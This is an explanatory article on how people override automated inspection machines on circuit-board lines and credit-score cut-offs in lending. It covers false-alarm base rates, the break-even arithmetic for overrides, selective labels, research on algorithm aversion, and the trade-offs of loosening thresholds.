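# Human override of automated decisions in quality control and credit scoring

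## How a person overrules an inspection machine or a credit score

Factories that mass-produce goods often inspect them by machine, and lenders who handle many applications often use a statistical score to decide on them. A person can usually still reverse the result. A worker on an assembly line can pass a product that the machine marked as defective, and a loan officer can lend to someone whose score was too low. An override is a person's decision on a single case that replaces the automated decision or recommendation.

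Companies let people override automated decisions because the systems make mistakes and work from limited information. A camera system can mistake harmless oxidation on copper for a flaw, and a credit score leaves out anything missing from the applicant's file. Workers also make mistakes, so they can override correct decisions.

A decision can be wrong in two ways. A wrong rejection turns away a good product or a borrower who would have repaid. A wrong acceptance, which inspection engineers also call an escape or a slip, passes a defective product or approves a loan that later defaults. These names are less ambiguous than the statistical terms "type I" and "type II" error, which quality engineers and credit analysts apply to opposite mistakes.

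### One circuit board

A printed circuit board is a flat plate that carries and connects electronic components. On a modern assembly line, a machine places the small components on the board, and a reflow oven then melts the solder that holds them. High-volume manufacturers typically put an automated optical inspection (AOI) system right after the oven, according to *DVQI* (2023), a paper presenting a commercial inspection product from DarwinAI.

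*Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (Pfab and Rothering, 2025) describes a system that photographs a circuit board and uses software to turn the images into physical measurements, such as how far a component has shifted or rotated. A test engineer has already specified which measurements to take and which values are acceptable. The software checks the measurements against those values and classifies each soldering spot as defective or not. The board moves on to the next production step if every spot passes, and goes to a manual inspection station if any spot fails.

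Suppose the engineer allows a resistor to sit 0.10 millimetres off its mark and the software measures 0.12. The limit of 0.10 is a threshold, the value at which the machine switches from accepting to rejecting, and the measurement of 0.12 plays the part that a score plays in lending. The board now carries a flag. If the joint is in fact sound, that flag is a false alarm: the machine has flagged a good product, and no person has yet ruled on it. (Engineers also say "false call" or "pseudo fault".)

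A verification operator checks the products that an inspection machine flags and decides whether each is really defective. *Verification of Inspection Results* (Kokott, 2017), written for a maker of inspection systems, describes the operator's workplace as a computer and monitor with software that shows an image of the suspected fault. The operator can also call up an angled view, a three-dimensional view and a picture of a good board for comparison. Kokott holds that a skilled operator can judge most cases from these images without looking at the physical board. This claim also favors his firm's software, since working from images lets one employee at a desk serve several lines. The operator can override the machine by dismissing the flag, in which case the board moves on, or confirm the flag and send the board to repair or scrap.

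In *AOI for Process Control*, an old trade article, Blake, an inspection engineer at a circuit-board manufacturer, describes how a defect can be missed or mishandled during setup, scanning, verification or repair. Whoever sets up the machine may exclude an area of the board that should have been examined. The flaw may be too small for the camera to detect. At verification, the operator may hold the part the wrong way round and look at the wrong spot, or misjudge how serious the flaw is. The repairer may botch the repair even if the defect was handled correctly at every earlier stage.

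The verification operator sees only the boards that the machine flagged, which limits what an override can do. He can save a good board from rejection or let a bad one through, but he can't catch a defect on a board that the machine passed.

### One loan application

Credit scoring uses an applicant's file where an inspection machine uses a photograph. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter from a manual for bank examiners published by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, explains how a lender builds a score for credit cards. Its text dates from March 2007. A modeller collects past accounts, normally at least 1,000 that went well and 1,000 that went badly, plus about 750 applicants whom the lender refused. For ordinary customers, "badly" usually means something like payments 90 days or more late, or a debt that the lender wrote off. The modeller then looks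 for facts that separate the good accounts from the bad, such as past repayment, current debts and time with the present employer. Each possible answer earns a number of points, and the applicant's total is the score.

Classic FICO scores, the best-known American credit scores, run from 300 to 850, and a higher number means a lower risk. They mainly rank people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on payments within 24 months. To turn a score into a probability of default, a lender has to compare its own borrowers' scores with how many of them later defaulted.

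A lender extends credit to applicants who score at or above a threshold, called the cut-off score, and refuses those below it. Management sets the cut-off by weighing the revenue from additional approvals against the cost of the additional bad accounts. Many lenders make the cut-off less rigid. FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024), another chapter of the same 2007 manual, describes systems that automatically approve applications in one range of scores and decline those in another. Some banks define a band of scores around the cut-off within which a person reviews the application. Lenders can also apply rules in addition to the score, for instance to count a bankruptcy on file separately.

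Suppose the cut-off is 640 and an applicant scores 628. The system refers her to a loan officer, who approves the loan after learning that she has just paid off a large debt that still appears in her credit report. This is a low-side override, in which the lender approves an applicant whose score fails the cut-off. In a high-side override, the lender refuses an applicant whose score passes. The FDIC says high-side overrides generally happen when damaging information about the applicant comes to light. A referral alone is not an override, since the officer could have agreed with the score and refused the applicant with 628 points.

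The FDIC sorts overrides by the reason for them. Informational overrides rest on facts that the scoring process did not include, as with the paid-off debt. Intuitional overrides rest on a person's judgment instead of the model. Policy overrides follow a special rule that management sets for a certain type of application. They fit the definition of an override least well, because management decides a whole group of cases in advance and nobody considers each one individually.

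Whether an override has any chance of being right depends partly on whether it rests on information or intuition. An officer who has information that the model lacks can in principle outperform it, even if he is worse at statistics. Often this is soft information, which is knowledge about a borrower that is hard to record as data, such as an impression from an interview. Of the grounds for an override, soft information is also the hardest to tell apart from a hunch afterward.

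On paper, a loan officer can overrule the machine in either direction, while a verification operator can only turn a rejection into an acceptance. In practice, an automatic approval may go through without anyone reviewing it, and the loan officer's power is then much like the operator's.

### Overriding a case, moving the threshold, ignoring the machine

An override changes one outcome without changing the machine, whereas a new threshold affects every later case. If the lender in the example lowers its cut-off from 640 to 620, it approves the applicant with 628 points, and everyone else who scores between those two numbers, without an override. Approvals that used to count as low-side overrides become ordinary ones, so a lender can reduce its low-side override rate while lending to the same people.

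The people who can overrule a single decision usually aren't the ones who set the threshold. In lending, management sets the cut-off score, and the FDIC treats lowering it as a strategic choice to grow the portfolio and accept higher losses. In inspection, a test engineer sets the acceptable values. Blake notes, however, that some machines let an operator select the imaging threshold by hand, and that operators tired of false alarms may choose one that lets real flaws past. Such an operator can deal with false alarms by changing the threshold or by dismissing single flags, but only the dismissals appear in the list of verdicts.

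Ignoring the machine differs from overriding it, although the two may look the same in the log. An operator who dismisses every flag without looking has judged none of the boards. The FDIC makes a similar point about lenders when it warns that a high volume of overrides amounts to having no cut-off score. It accepts that override rates may rise for a while when a bank moves to a new scoring system, until the staff have reasonable confidence in it.

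### When overrides reduce errors

Simple algebra shows how good a person must be for overrides to help. Let *a* be the probability that the machine's decision is right. Let *w* be the share of its wrong decisions that the person overrides, and *c* the share of its right ones. Because there are only two possible verdicts, an override always corrects a wrong decision and makes a right one wrong.

Without a person the error rate is 1 − *a*. With him, the errors that remain are the ones he failed to catch plus the ones he introduced:

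(1 − *a*)(1 − *w*) + *a*·*c*

This is smaller than 1 − *a* only if

(1 − *a*)*w* > *a*·*c*

The left side is the number of wrong decisions the person corrects, and the right side is the number of correct decisions the person makes wrong. Overrides reduce the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are correct.

In an invented example, a machine decides 1,000 cases and gets 96% of them right, which leaves 40 errors. A person reviewing the decisions catches 60% of the errors and corrects 24. To break even, he can wrongly override at most 24 of the 960 right decisions, so *c*, the share of right decisions he overrides, can be at most 2.5%. If he overrides 5% of them, he adds 48 errors, and the total rises from 40 to 64. If he overrides 2%, he adds about 19, and the total falls to about 35.

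An operator who catches well over half of the machine's mistakes and leaves 95% of its good decisions alone sounds like a careful worker, and yet he has made the result 60% worse. The reason is the base he works from. Good decisions outnumber bad ones by 24 to 1, so he has to be more than 24 times as likely to override a wrong decision as a right one. The better the machine, the harder this becomes. The same arithmetic, with *w* held at 60%, gives these limits:

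| Machine right in | Person may override at most this share of its right decisions |
|---|---|
| 80% of cases | 15% |
| 90% of cases | 6.7% |
| 96% of cases | 2.5% |
| 99% of cases | 0.6% |

Over-reliance, which means accepting a machine's output without checking it enough to catch its errors, keeps *w* low. Algorithm aversion, which means relying on an algorithm less than its accuracy warrants, usually appears as a *c* above the break-even point. If a person's overrides are unrelated to whether the machine is right, *w* equals *c* and the condition reduces to 1 − *a* > *a*, so overriding reduces errors only if the machine is wrong more than half the time.

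That last case is plausible because *a* describes only the cases that the person handles. Imagine 10,000 boards, of which 20 are defective. The machine flags all 20 and also 80 good ones. It is right about 99.2% of all boards, but about only 20 of the 100 that reach the operator. For him *a* is 0.2, so he can improve the results even if he is often wrong. The share of false flags in real factories may differ, but this is why a verification operator can be worth his wages even when the machine's overall accuracy is excellent.

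The two shares *w* and *c* can also vary for the same person. *Signal detection for human error correction in quality control* (1995) models inspectors whose two error rates change with the proportion of incoming items that are defective, and treats constant error rates as one extreme. A further check by another person also helps less than one might hope. *Pairing human and machine-vision in industrial inspection tasks* (1993) points to a "fault rate effect", in which inspectors detect fewer defects with each successive round of reinspection.

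### When the two errors have different costs

A wrong rejection and a wrong acceptance are seldom equally bad, but counting errors treats them as if they were. If the operator with the 100 flags dismissed every one without looking, the errors would fall from 80 to 20, but all 20 would be defective boards shipped to customers. If shipping a defective board costs the firm 50 times as much as rejecting a good one, its losses would rise from 80 units to 1,000.

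The condition must therefore include the costs of the two errors. Let *R* be the cost of a wrong rejection, *A* the cost of a wrong acceptance, and *p* the share of a person's overrides that are right. When the person turns rejections into acceptances, each correct override saves *R* and each mistaken one costs *A*, so the overrides reduce the total cost only if *p* is greater than *A*/(*A* + *R*). If the two costs are equal, this is the earlier condition of one half. If a wrong acceptance costs 50 times as much as a wrong rejection, the person has to be right about 98% of the time.

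Pfab and Rothering's paper covers false-alarm reduction, in which engineers put a second model between the inspection machine and the operator to clear some flags before a person sees them. This is not an override, because software clears the flags, but the same quantities apply. The share of false alarms that the model clears corresponds to *w*, and the share of real defects that it wrongly clears, which Pfab and Rothering call the slip rate, corresponds to *c*. They ask for a model that clears at least 40% of false alarms with a slip rate of at most 1%, and call these realistic requirements from the shop floor. They reason that a slip disturbs later production steps, while a false alarm left in the queue only gives the operator the same work as before. They also criticise earlier studies for relying on plain accuracy, which counts both errors equally.

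In lending, how often overrides must be right to benefit the lender depends on their direction. Suppose, again for illustration, that a default costs ten times what a good loan earns. Low-side overrides, which approve applicants the score would reject, make money only if more than about 91% of the borrowers repay. High-side overrides, which refuse applicants the score would approve, save money if just over 9% of those applicants would have defaulted. An officer can therefore be wrong about nine in ten of the applicants he refuses this way and still save the lender money, though this calculation leaves out what the applicants lose.

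### Why the quality of overrides is hard to measure

All of this assumes that someone knows which decisions were right, but a lender never finds out whether the many applicants it refused would have repaid. Statisticians call this problem selective labels, because earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) traces the term to research on bail by Lakkaraju and colleagues and gives bank lending as another example. When a bank tests a model on its own records, it measures the model's error only among the people it accepted, and the error may be quite different among those it refused.

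What comes to light depends on what the person did:

| The person's decision | What anyone learns later |
|---|---|
| Operator dismisses a flag | A real defect may surface in a later test or at the customer's; a good board attracts no further attention |
| Operator confirms a flag | Usually little, since repair or scrapping removes the evidence |
| Officer approves below the cut-off (low-side) | Whether the borrower repays |
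| Officer refuses above the cut-off (high-side) | Nothing about repayment |

A lender can therefore grade each low-side override after waiting long enough, but it has no direct way to grade high-side ones. Even the low-side record shows only how the approved borrowers turned out. It does not show which of the refused applicants below the cut-off would have repaid, and the lender cannot compute *w* without that information.

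Lenders fill the gap with reject inference, a procedure that uses assumptions to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved if the bank had accepted them. Banks could instead lend to some of these applicants and track their repayment, but the FDIC explains that they avoid this because making bad loans just to improve a model would cost too much. The FDIC also warns in its manual that overrides can seriously compromise the validation of a model. One reason is that borrowers whom an officer picked from below the cut-off are not typical of the people there, so their good repayment is weak evidence that the cut-off is too high.

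Soft information, such as a loan officer's impression from an interview, makes the comparison even harder. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains a single answer from data of this kind under two assumptions. In lending, these are that approved and refused applicants with the same recorded data are equally likely to repay, and that every kind of applicant has some real chance of approval. An officer who acts on an impression breaks the first assumption if the impression helps predict repayment. When the decision-maker saw more than the records hold, the paper reports only partial identification, which means that the data narrow the answer to a range. The overrides with the best claim to be right are therefore also the hardest to check from the records.

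The problem is easier in inspection, because a board's condition is a physical fact that a factory can check again, though most don't. Pfab and Rothering describe false calls as boards that the operator later deems non-defective. Where that verdict is the only standard, a bad board that the operator passes is counted as another false alarm by the machine. *DVQI* cites a Sandia National Laboratories finding that human inspectors miss 20% to 30% of defects across several types of inspection task. The paper presents an automated alternative, and the figure helps its case, but even half that error rate would matter to anyone who treats operators' verdicts as the truth.

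Some inspectors also check items that the software has passed. *Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface* (2023) describes a system for checking particle detector sensors in which software selects suspicious images for a human inspector. The team adds 10% of the images that the software classified as normal, so that the inspector has a chance to find missed flaws. This also counters a risk the team identified, that an inspector shown only suspicious images will tend to confirm them all as anomalous. A lender cannot do the equivalent from its files, because it would have to lend to rejected applicants to find out whether they would repay.

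Lenders can always calculate how often their staff overrule the score. *Retail Lending* (2021), a handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, gives the formulas. The low-side override rate is the number of approvals below the cut-off divided by all applicants below it. The high-side rate is the number of refusals at or above the cut-off divided by all applicants at or above it. If 300 applicants fall below the cut-off and the lender approves 30 of them, the low-side rate is 10%. If 700 pass and the lender refuses 35, the high-side rate is 5%. Lenders can get both denominators from the scores, but no file lists the machine's wrong and right decisions, which are the denominators of *w* and *c* respectively.

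Two reviewers can have the same override rate and opposite effects on the number of errors. The reviewer in the earlier example who raised the errors from 40 to 64 made 72 overrides in 1,000 cases, and 24 of them were right. A colleague who also made 72 overrides but got 38 right would have reduced the errors to 36. A monthly report would show an override rate of 7.2% for both.

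## False alarms, visible errors and the loss of trust

A verification operator sees only the boards that the inspection machine has flagged. When defects are rare, most of those boards are good, so he can watch even an accurate machine make mistakes all day, for years. His low opinion of it may be due more to the factory's low defect rate than to any fault in the machine.

### Why most flags are false

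If a line produces 10,000 boards, 50 of them defective, a machine that detects 98% of defects will flag 49 defective boards and miss 1. If it also flags 3% of the 9,950 good boards, it adds about 299 false alarms. The operator then gets about 348 flagged boards, and the machine is wrong about 86% of them, even though it classified about 97% of all the boards correctly.

Let *d* be the share of boards that are defective, *s* the share of defective boards that the machine flags, and *f* the share of good boards that it flags. Then:

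share of flags that are real = *d*·*s* / (*d*·*s* + (1 − *d*)·*f*)

A higher detection rate would barely raise the share of flags that are real. Even a machine that caught all 50 defects would be wrong about 86% of its flags. Better production lowers that share, to less than 8% if process engineers halve the number of defective boards to 25 and leave the machine unchanged. A large improvement requires fewer false alarms. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 3% to about 0.5% before half of the flags were real. Engineers can lower it by loosening the limits, but the machine will then miss more defects.

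If a circuit board has 500 components and each independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of triggering a false alarm, about 39% of good boards will have at least one. Siemens reported a similar rate in a case study of its plant in Rastatt, Germany, where only 60% of boards passed optical inspection the first time and 97.5% of the rest were false alarms. Out of every 10,000 boards, operators had to check 4,000 by hand to find about 100 real faults, or one in 40. The case study is promotional, so the plant's false alarm rate may have been unusually high to begin with.

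The formula also works for a credit score, if a flag stands for a refusal and a defect for a borrower who would default. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 applicants would default, and that the lender's cut-off excludes 36 of them and 20% of the other 940. The lender refuses 224 people, 84% of whom would have repaid. This record is nearly as poor as the inspection machine's. But while the machine's operator can see a false alarm on his screen within seconds, the loan officer never sees these errors, because people who get no loan leave no repayment history.

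### What a stream of false alarms does to checking

Suppose the operator in the example passes 10% of the boards that the machine correctly flagged as defective. The number of defective boards reaching customers then rises from one to about six, and the machine had flagged all but one of them.

He has also rescued up to 299 good boards, which may outweigh the defects he let through. If an escape costs 50 times as much as a wrong rejection, as in the earlier example, those rescues save up to 299 units and each real flag he dismisses costs 50. Dismissing six real flags, or about 12% of them, cancels the whole gain. At 10%, his overrides save at most about 50 units overall.

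Practitioners think false alarms raise this percentage. Blake, the circuit-board engineer, attributes most misses at verification to fatigue in operators who have to sort through many false calls. He writes that when a real flaw finally appears, they often miss it out of habit. An article in I-Connect007, an electronics trade outlet, mentions panels on which machines caught three or four defects among hundreds of false alarms. According to the article, operators verifying such panels become less sharp, and real defects inevitably escape.

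Part of the habit is reasonable. In the example, a flagged board is about six times as likely to be good as bad. To be right as often as possible, an operator should therefore confirm a defect only if the image is more than six times as likely to come from a bad board as from a good one, and pass the unclear boards. *Pairing human and machine-vision in industrial inspection tasks* similarly models the inspector as a "conservative signal detector", someone who needs strong evidence before reporting a defect.

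The costs justify a stricter rule. If an escape costs 50 times as much as an unnecessary repair, the operator should dismiss a flag only when the image is at least eight times as likely to come from a good board as from a defective one, and send unclear cases to repair. His daily experience supports the lenient rule, because nearly every flag he dismisses was false. The cost of an escape usually appears elsewhere weeks later, and he may never hear of it.

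Published accounts of a single dismissed flag are uncommon. In *STEP 9*, Anderson describes a board from a line with inspection machines at several stages. Before placing components, a factory prints solder paste onto the board through a stencil. A machine at this stage detected excess paste bridging contacts that should stay separate, but the operator did not fully deal with the flag and let the board go on to placement and soldering. A second machine found the bridge after the solder had set. Engineers traced the fault to coating material near the contacts, which had lifted the stencil and let paste get underneath.

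Anderson was a sales manager for inspection systems at Omron, and his article is about the value of linking several machines' data. He doesn't explain why the operator let the board through. The operator may have become used to false alarms, but the remedy included instructing operators on this kind of fault, so the operator may not have known what to do. Without the second machine, the first flag might well have been recorded as a false alarm.

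It is hard to find peer-reviewed measurements of how often operators on working production lines dismiss correct flags. Testers more often measure the machines. Another I-Connect007 article describes a trial in which engineers worked with five vendors of optical inspection systems, using five test boards with 246 components each, and counted the machines' missed defects and false calls. Two of the systems missed only a few percent of the defects. The trial did not measure how well people verified the flags. The 10% in the example is an assumption. The claim that false alarms make factory operators careless rests mainly on testimony from people who work in factories.

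### Trust in experiments on inspection

In the laboratory study *Measurement of human trust in a hybrid inspection system*, Jiang, Khasawneh and colleagues (2004) examined systems that divide inspection between a person and a computer. They varied whether the system's errors were false alarms or misses, and found that the type of error affected people's trust. They also asked which of four components best predicted a person's overall trust: competence, predictability, reliability or faith. Faith here means roughly the belief that a system will cope in situations where the user has not yet seen it work.

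Master, Jiang and colleagues (2005), in *Measurement of trust over time in hybrid inspection systems*, measured trust over three blocks of trials with a conservative, a risky and a neutral system. In signal detection terms, a conservative system flags few items and tends to miss defects, while a risky one flags many and tends to raise false alarms. Overall trust changed significantly between stages for these two systems but not for the neutral one.

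Faith helped predict overall trust in every block for both the conservative and the risky system. For the conservative system, predictability was also a predictor from the second block onward. Competence was important for the risky system, and reliability for the neutral one. The result for the risky system makes sense at a verification station, where each false alarm shows the operator a sound joint that the machine flagged as bad. The operator could naturally conclude that the machine is incompetent. But a low trust rating doesn't mean that the operator dismisses flags, since an operator who distrusts the machine may inspect the joints more carefully.

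People also have trouble telling whether a machine has become less reliable. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 60 participants used an automated aid to look for scratches on smartphone screens. The aid was right 75% or 90% of the time during training. Over the next 100 screens, its reliability stayed the same or dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. Participants checked each verdict and pressed a button if they thought the aid had deteriorated. Each participant completed 12 such scenarios.

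The fitted curves imply that by the end of the 100 screens, a typical participant had about a 31% chance of reporting a decline in the 75% aid when there had been none, and about a 9% chance for the 90% aid. When the reliability of the 90% aid did fall by 5 points, the chance of a report was only about 55%. Tan and colleagues estimate that after just 20 screens, reliability would have had to fall by 16 to 18 points before half of the participants reported it. The 16-to-18-point estimate is rough because it lies beyond the largest drop in the experiment.

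Chance explains much of this difficulty. An aid that is right 90% of the time makes an average of 10 errors in 100 screens, but the number commonly varies by about 3 in either direction, so five extra errors stand out only moderately. The 75% aid makes 25 errors on average and the normal variation is more than 4, so five extra errors stand out even less. An inspector who judges a machine by one shift's mistakes can easily reject one that hasn't changed or keep trusting one that has. Tan and colleagues combined false alarms and misses in their curves, so their analysis doesn't show whether people notice false alarms or misses sooner.

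### Giving up on a model after seeing it err

Psychologists have studied the loss of trust more thoroughly with forecasts than with products. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people could bet on a statistical model or on a human forecaster. In the first, 361 participants played a business school admissions officer. They read real application files, which included details such as test scores and interview quality, and estimated each student's performance as a percentile among classmates.

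The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the right answer after each. Another group saw the model's forecasts along with the right answers, a third saw both the model's and their own, and the control group skipped the practice. Everyone then faced ten more forecasts, each worth $1 if it came within five percentiles of the truth. They had to choose in advance whether to be paid for the model's forecasts or their own on all ten.

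The model was the better choice. Among participants who saw both sets of practice forecasts, their own were off by 26.7 percentiles on average and the model's by 23.1. But people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Seeing their own larger errors did not deter people from choosing their own forecasts in the same way.

This also happened in a task where the model was much better than the participants. They guessed how each US state ranked by number of departing airline passengers, and their average error was nearly twice the model's. Across all five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both the model and a human make forecasts saw the model outperform the human, and even they were generally more reluctant to bet on it than people who had never seen it perform. That difference was not statistically significant in the first airline experiment,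 which had 410 participants, but it was in a repeat with 1,036.

A loss of confidence in the model may explain this. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 in the first experiment's control group and 2.49 in the group that had seen only the model's forecasts. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts averaged 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own, a difference that could be due to chance. Many participants also began with unrealistic expectations of the model. In the larger airline experiment, people with no experience of the task expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly.

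The effect was reliable but far from total. In the larger airline experiment, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Among them, 63% of those who had not seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had seen it perform and make mistakes.

### Trusting an algorithm before it errs

People who know nothing about an algorithm's record often start out in its favor. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, had participants make an estimate, receive advice, and then revise the estimate if they wanted to. Everyone in an experiment received the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The measure was the weight on advice:

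weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A person guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, reads the advice "163" and settles on 152. The person moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, and so gave the advice a weight of 45%. Ignoring the advice would give it a weight of 0%, and adopting it would give it 100%.

| What participants estimated | Weight when the advice came "from an algorithm" | Weight when it came "from people" |
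|---|---|---|
| A man's weight from a photograph | 45% | 30% |
| A song's place in the charts | 37% | 21% |
| How someone would rate a possible date | 38% | 26% |

Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers to predict the dating result, and on average they expected the opposite.

In another experiment, Logg and colleagues used the airline task from Dietvorst and colleagues but did not show participants any results. Of the participants choosing between the algorithm and another participant, 88% chose the algorithm. When the alternative was their own estimate, 66% did. A person who overrides a machine is always choosing their own judgment over its output, so the 66% figure is more relevant to operators and loan officers.

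The findings of Dietvorst and colleagues are compatible with those of Logg and colleagues. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants in the Dietvorst studies who had not seen the model perform liked it at least as well as the human forecaster. This preference was weaker among participants who had seen the model make mistakes.

Professionals gave little weight to an algorithm's advice even without having seen it make a mistake. Logg and colleagues gave the same questions to 301 people recruited online and to 70 US national security professionals, who made forecasts more often in their jobs. The questions covered a man's weight, Tesla's deliveries and two political events. The online group gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals gave little weight to either, and their forecasts were less accurate than the online group's when the advice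 came from an algorithm. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which experts also relied less on a decision rule and did worse as a result.

### Inspectors and loan officers

None of these participants worked as circuit board inspectors or loan officers, so applying the results to either job takes some inference. An experienced verification operator most resembles the participants who watched a model err, but the decisions he sees make the machine look less accurate than it is. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people all of the model's practice forecasts, good and bad, whereas the operator in the example sees 299 false alarms and none of the 9,651 good boards that the machine correctly passed. He also rarely learns of his own mistakes.

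Participants in the laboratory, however, had to accept or reject the model for a series of cases before seeing any of them, whereas the operator decides on each flag while looking at a picture of the joint. He can therefore distrust the machine and still confirm a defect when he sees one. Distrust probably does most harm when the image is ambiguous, and the betting experiments don't measure that harm.

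People may also turn away from a faulty algorithm because they assume that it can't improve. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven studies of consumers that this assumption, which is often mistaken, makes them avoid algorithmic advice. But the assumption is correct for many inspection machines. If an engineer has fixed the acceptable values, the machine will keep flagging the same harmless reflection however often the operator dismisses it.

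A loan officer sees much less evidence of the score's mistakes, because even defaults among approved borrowers take months or years to appear. In this respect he resembles the participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments, who had seen no results. Most of them favored the algorithm, but the officer makes predictions for a living, as the national security professionals did. If he behaves like those professionals, he will discount a colleague's opinion about as readily as the score, and what looks like algorithm aversion will partly be confidence in his own judgment. Records of loan officers' overrides are a better test of this than any experiment with forecasters.

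People welcome algorithms in some tasks and resist them in others. MIT Sloan's *Why Our Minds Sometimes Say No* (2025) describes a meta-analysis by Jackson Lu and colleagues, which pools many earlier results to explain why. The analysis attributes the difference to whether people consider the AI more capable than a human and whether they think the task calls for attention to the individual. By this account, people will use an AI to forecast stock prices but hesitate to let it diagnose their skin cancer.

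The two occupations probably fall on different sides of this distinction. A solder joint doesn't need personal treatment, so an operator's attitude should depend mostly on whether he considers the machine capable, which he has to judge by its false alarms. A loan officer can accept that the score is good at predicting default and still feel that an applicant's circumstances deserve a hearing. Better accuracy would therefore increase the operator's trust more than the officer's. This is a prediction from the framework, and Lu and colleagues did not study these two jobs in particular. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025), which pools 32 experimental studies on reducing algorithm aversion, gives another reason for caution, because it points out that earlier work tested remedies within single domains.

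People sometimes reject an algorithm's advice for reasons that have little to do with its source. Lee and Sinchaisri, in *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, discuss an earlier experiment in which 1,011 participants played an online game managing a virtual kitchen. When the chef left, one group received an algorithm's tip to let the slow server cook twice, and another received a human tip to let the server cook once. Players followed the algorithm's tip between 24% and 48% of the time and the human tip between 83% and 88%, although the algorithm's tip was better. Nearly a fifth of those who received the algorithm's tip found the optimal solution in the last round, compared with fewer than 1% in the other groups.

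The tips differed in content as well as origin, so the gap doesn't measure dislike of algorithms. Many players ignored the better tip because it seemed wrong to give a slow cook more cooking. Others tried it once and dropped it after a bad round, though the problem may have been how they fitted it into their plan. Kitchen games are very different from work in factories and banks, but a correct flag can seem just as implausible to an operator who sees nothing wrong in the picture.

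### Distrust of a poor machine and of a good one

Calling every doubt about a machine "aversion" assumes that the machine deserves trust. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, observe that writers use the term for people who reject an algorithm that outperforms humans, one whose relative performance nobody knows, or even one that does worse than humans. Only the first group is clearly making a mistake, and Sunstein and Gaffe allow that even someone in that group may have a good reason in a particular case. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates reluctance based on beliefs about an algorithm's ability from reluctance based on a dislike of algorithms. Evidence can correct a false belief about ability, but it is less likely to persuade someone who would rather not use the algorithm even if it is better.

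An inspection machine is better judged by how much a flag raises the probability that a board is defective than by the share of its flags that are false. In the invented example, 0.5% of all boards are defective but 14% of the flagged ones are, so a flagged board is 28 times as likely as an average one to be defective. At Rastatt, the real faults among the flags amounted to 1% of all boards, so the overall defect rate was at least 1%. A flagged board there had a 2.5% chance of a real fault, which made it at most two and a half times as likely as an average board to be defective. The great majority of flags were false in both cases, but an operator who complained that flags meant very little would have been right only at Rastatt.

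The operator would find it hard to tell from the verdicts alone which kind of machine he had. Suppose a much worse machine flags 31% of good boards and detects 98% of defects. On a line where 5% of boards are defective, 14% of its flags would be real, the same share as in the original example. He would have ten times as many boards to check, but the mix of real and false flags would be the same. To tell the two machines apart, he also needs to know how many boards passed without a flag and how many of those were defective.

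Even well-founded distrust of a machine doesn't justify dismissing its flags without checking them. An operator at Rastatt who did this would have been right 97.5% of the time. At the 50-to-1 cost ratio he needs to be right about 98% of the time, so even there dismissing every flag would have cost slightly more than rejecting every flagged board. In the invented example he would be right only 86% of the time, and the escapes would cost about eight times what he saved.

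## What happens when thresholds are loosened

Operators who are tired of false alarms can dismiss them one by one or ask an engineer to widen the machine's limits so that fewer appear. For example, the machine that flags any resistor more than 0.10 millimetres off its mark may flag many sound joints that measure 0.11 or 0.12. If the operators complain and the engineer raises the limit to 0.15, most of the flags disappear, including those on the few defective joints that measure between 0.10 and 0.15. The boards with those defects then go to the next production step without a person looking at them. When some of them fail at a customer's, the records show that the machine passed them, and people who already doubted its flags start to doubt its passes too.

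The plant may then tighten the limit again, which brings back the false alarms and complaints. Distrust is therefore both a reason for loosening the limit and a result of it.

In *Using AOI false call reduction software increases first pass yield*, Siemens' case study of the Rastatt plant, manager Tobias Morlock says the plant usually responded to false alarms by having experts adjust the machine settings. He says tired operators approved more faulty boards, but does not say whether the adjustments let more defects through.

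### Sensitivity and threshold

Moving a threshold changes how readily a machine flags boards, but not how well it can tell good boards from bad ones. That second quantity is its sensitivity. (Many engineers and doctors use "sensitivity" for the share of defects detected, which does depend on the threshold.)

Imagine that the machine combines its measurements of each board into one suspicion score. The scores of good boards form a bell curve around a low average, and those of defective boards form an equally wide bell curve around a higher one. Let *D* be the distance between the two averages and *t* the distance from the good boards' average to the threshold, both in standard deviations. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, the share *f* of good boards that the machine flags and the share *s* of defective boards that it flags are:

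*f* = 1 − Φ(*t*)

*s* = 1 − Φ(*t* − *D*)

The machine in the earlier example flagged 3% of good boards and 98% of defective ones. These rates imply a *t* of about 1.88 and a *D* of about 3.94. An engineer can change *t* in a minute, but raising *D* takes better lighting, sharper cameras or more informative measurements. With *D* fixed, and with 50 defective boards among 10,000, loosening the threshold has these effects:

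| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | False alarms | Defects flagged | Defects missed | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 98% | 299 | 49 | 1 | 14% |
| 1% | 95% | 100 | 47 | 3 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 10 | 40 | 10 | 80% |

The first step removes about 120 false alarms for each additional defect that the machine misses. The second step removes only about 12, because the threshold has moved to a region with few good boards left and many more defective ones.

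Overall accuracy does not show the increase in missed defects. The machine makes about 300 errors of both kinds combined at the first setting, 102 at the second and 20 at the third. A manager who looked only at that total would choose the third setting, where the machine misses ten times as many defects as at the first.

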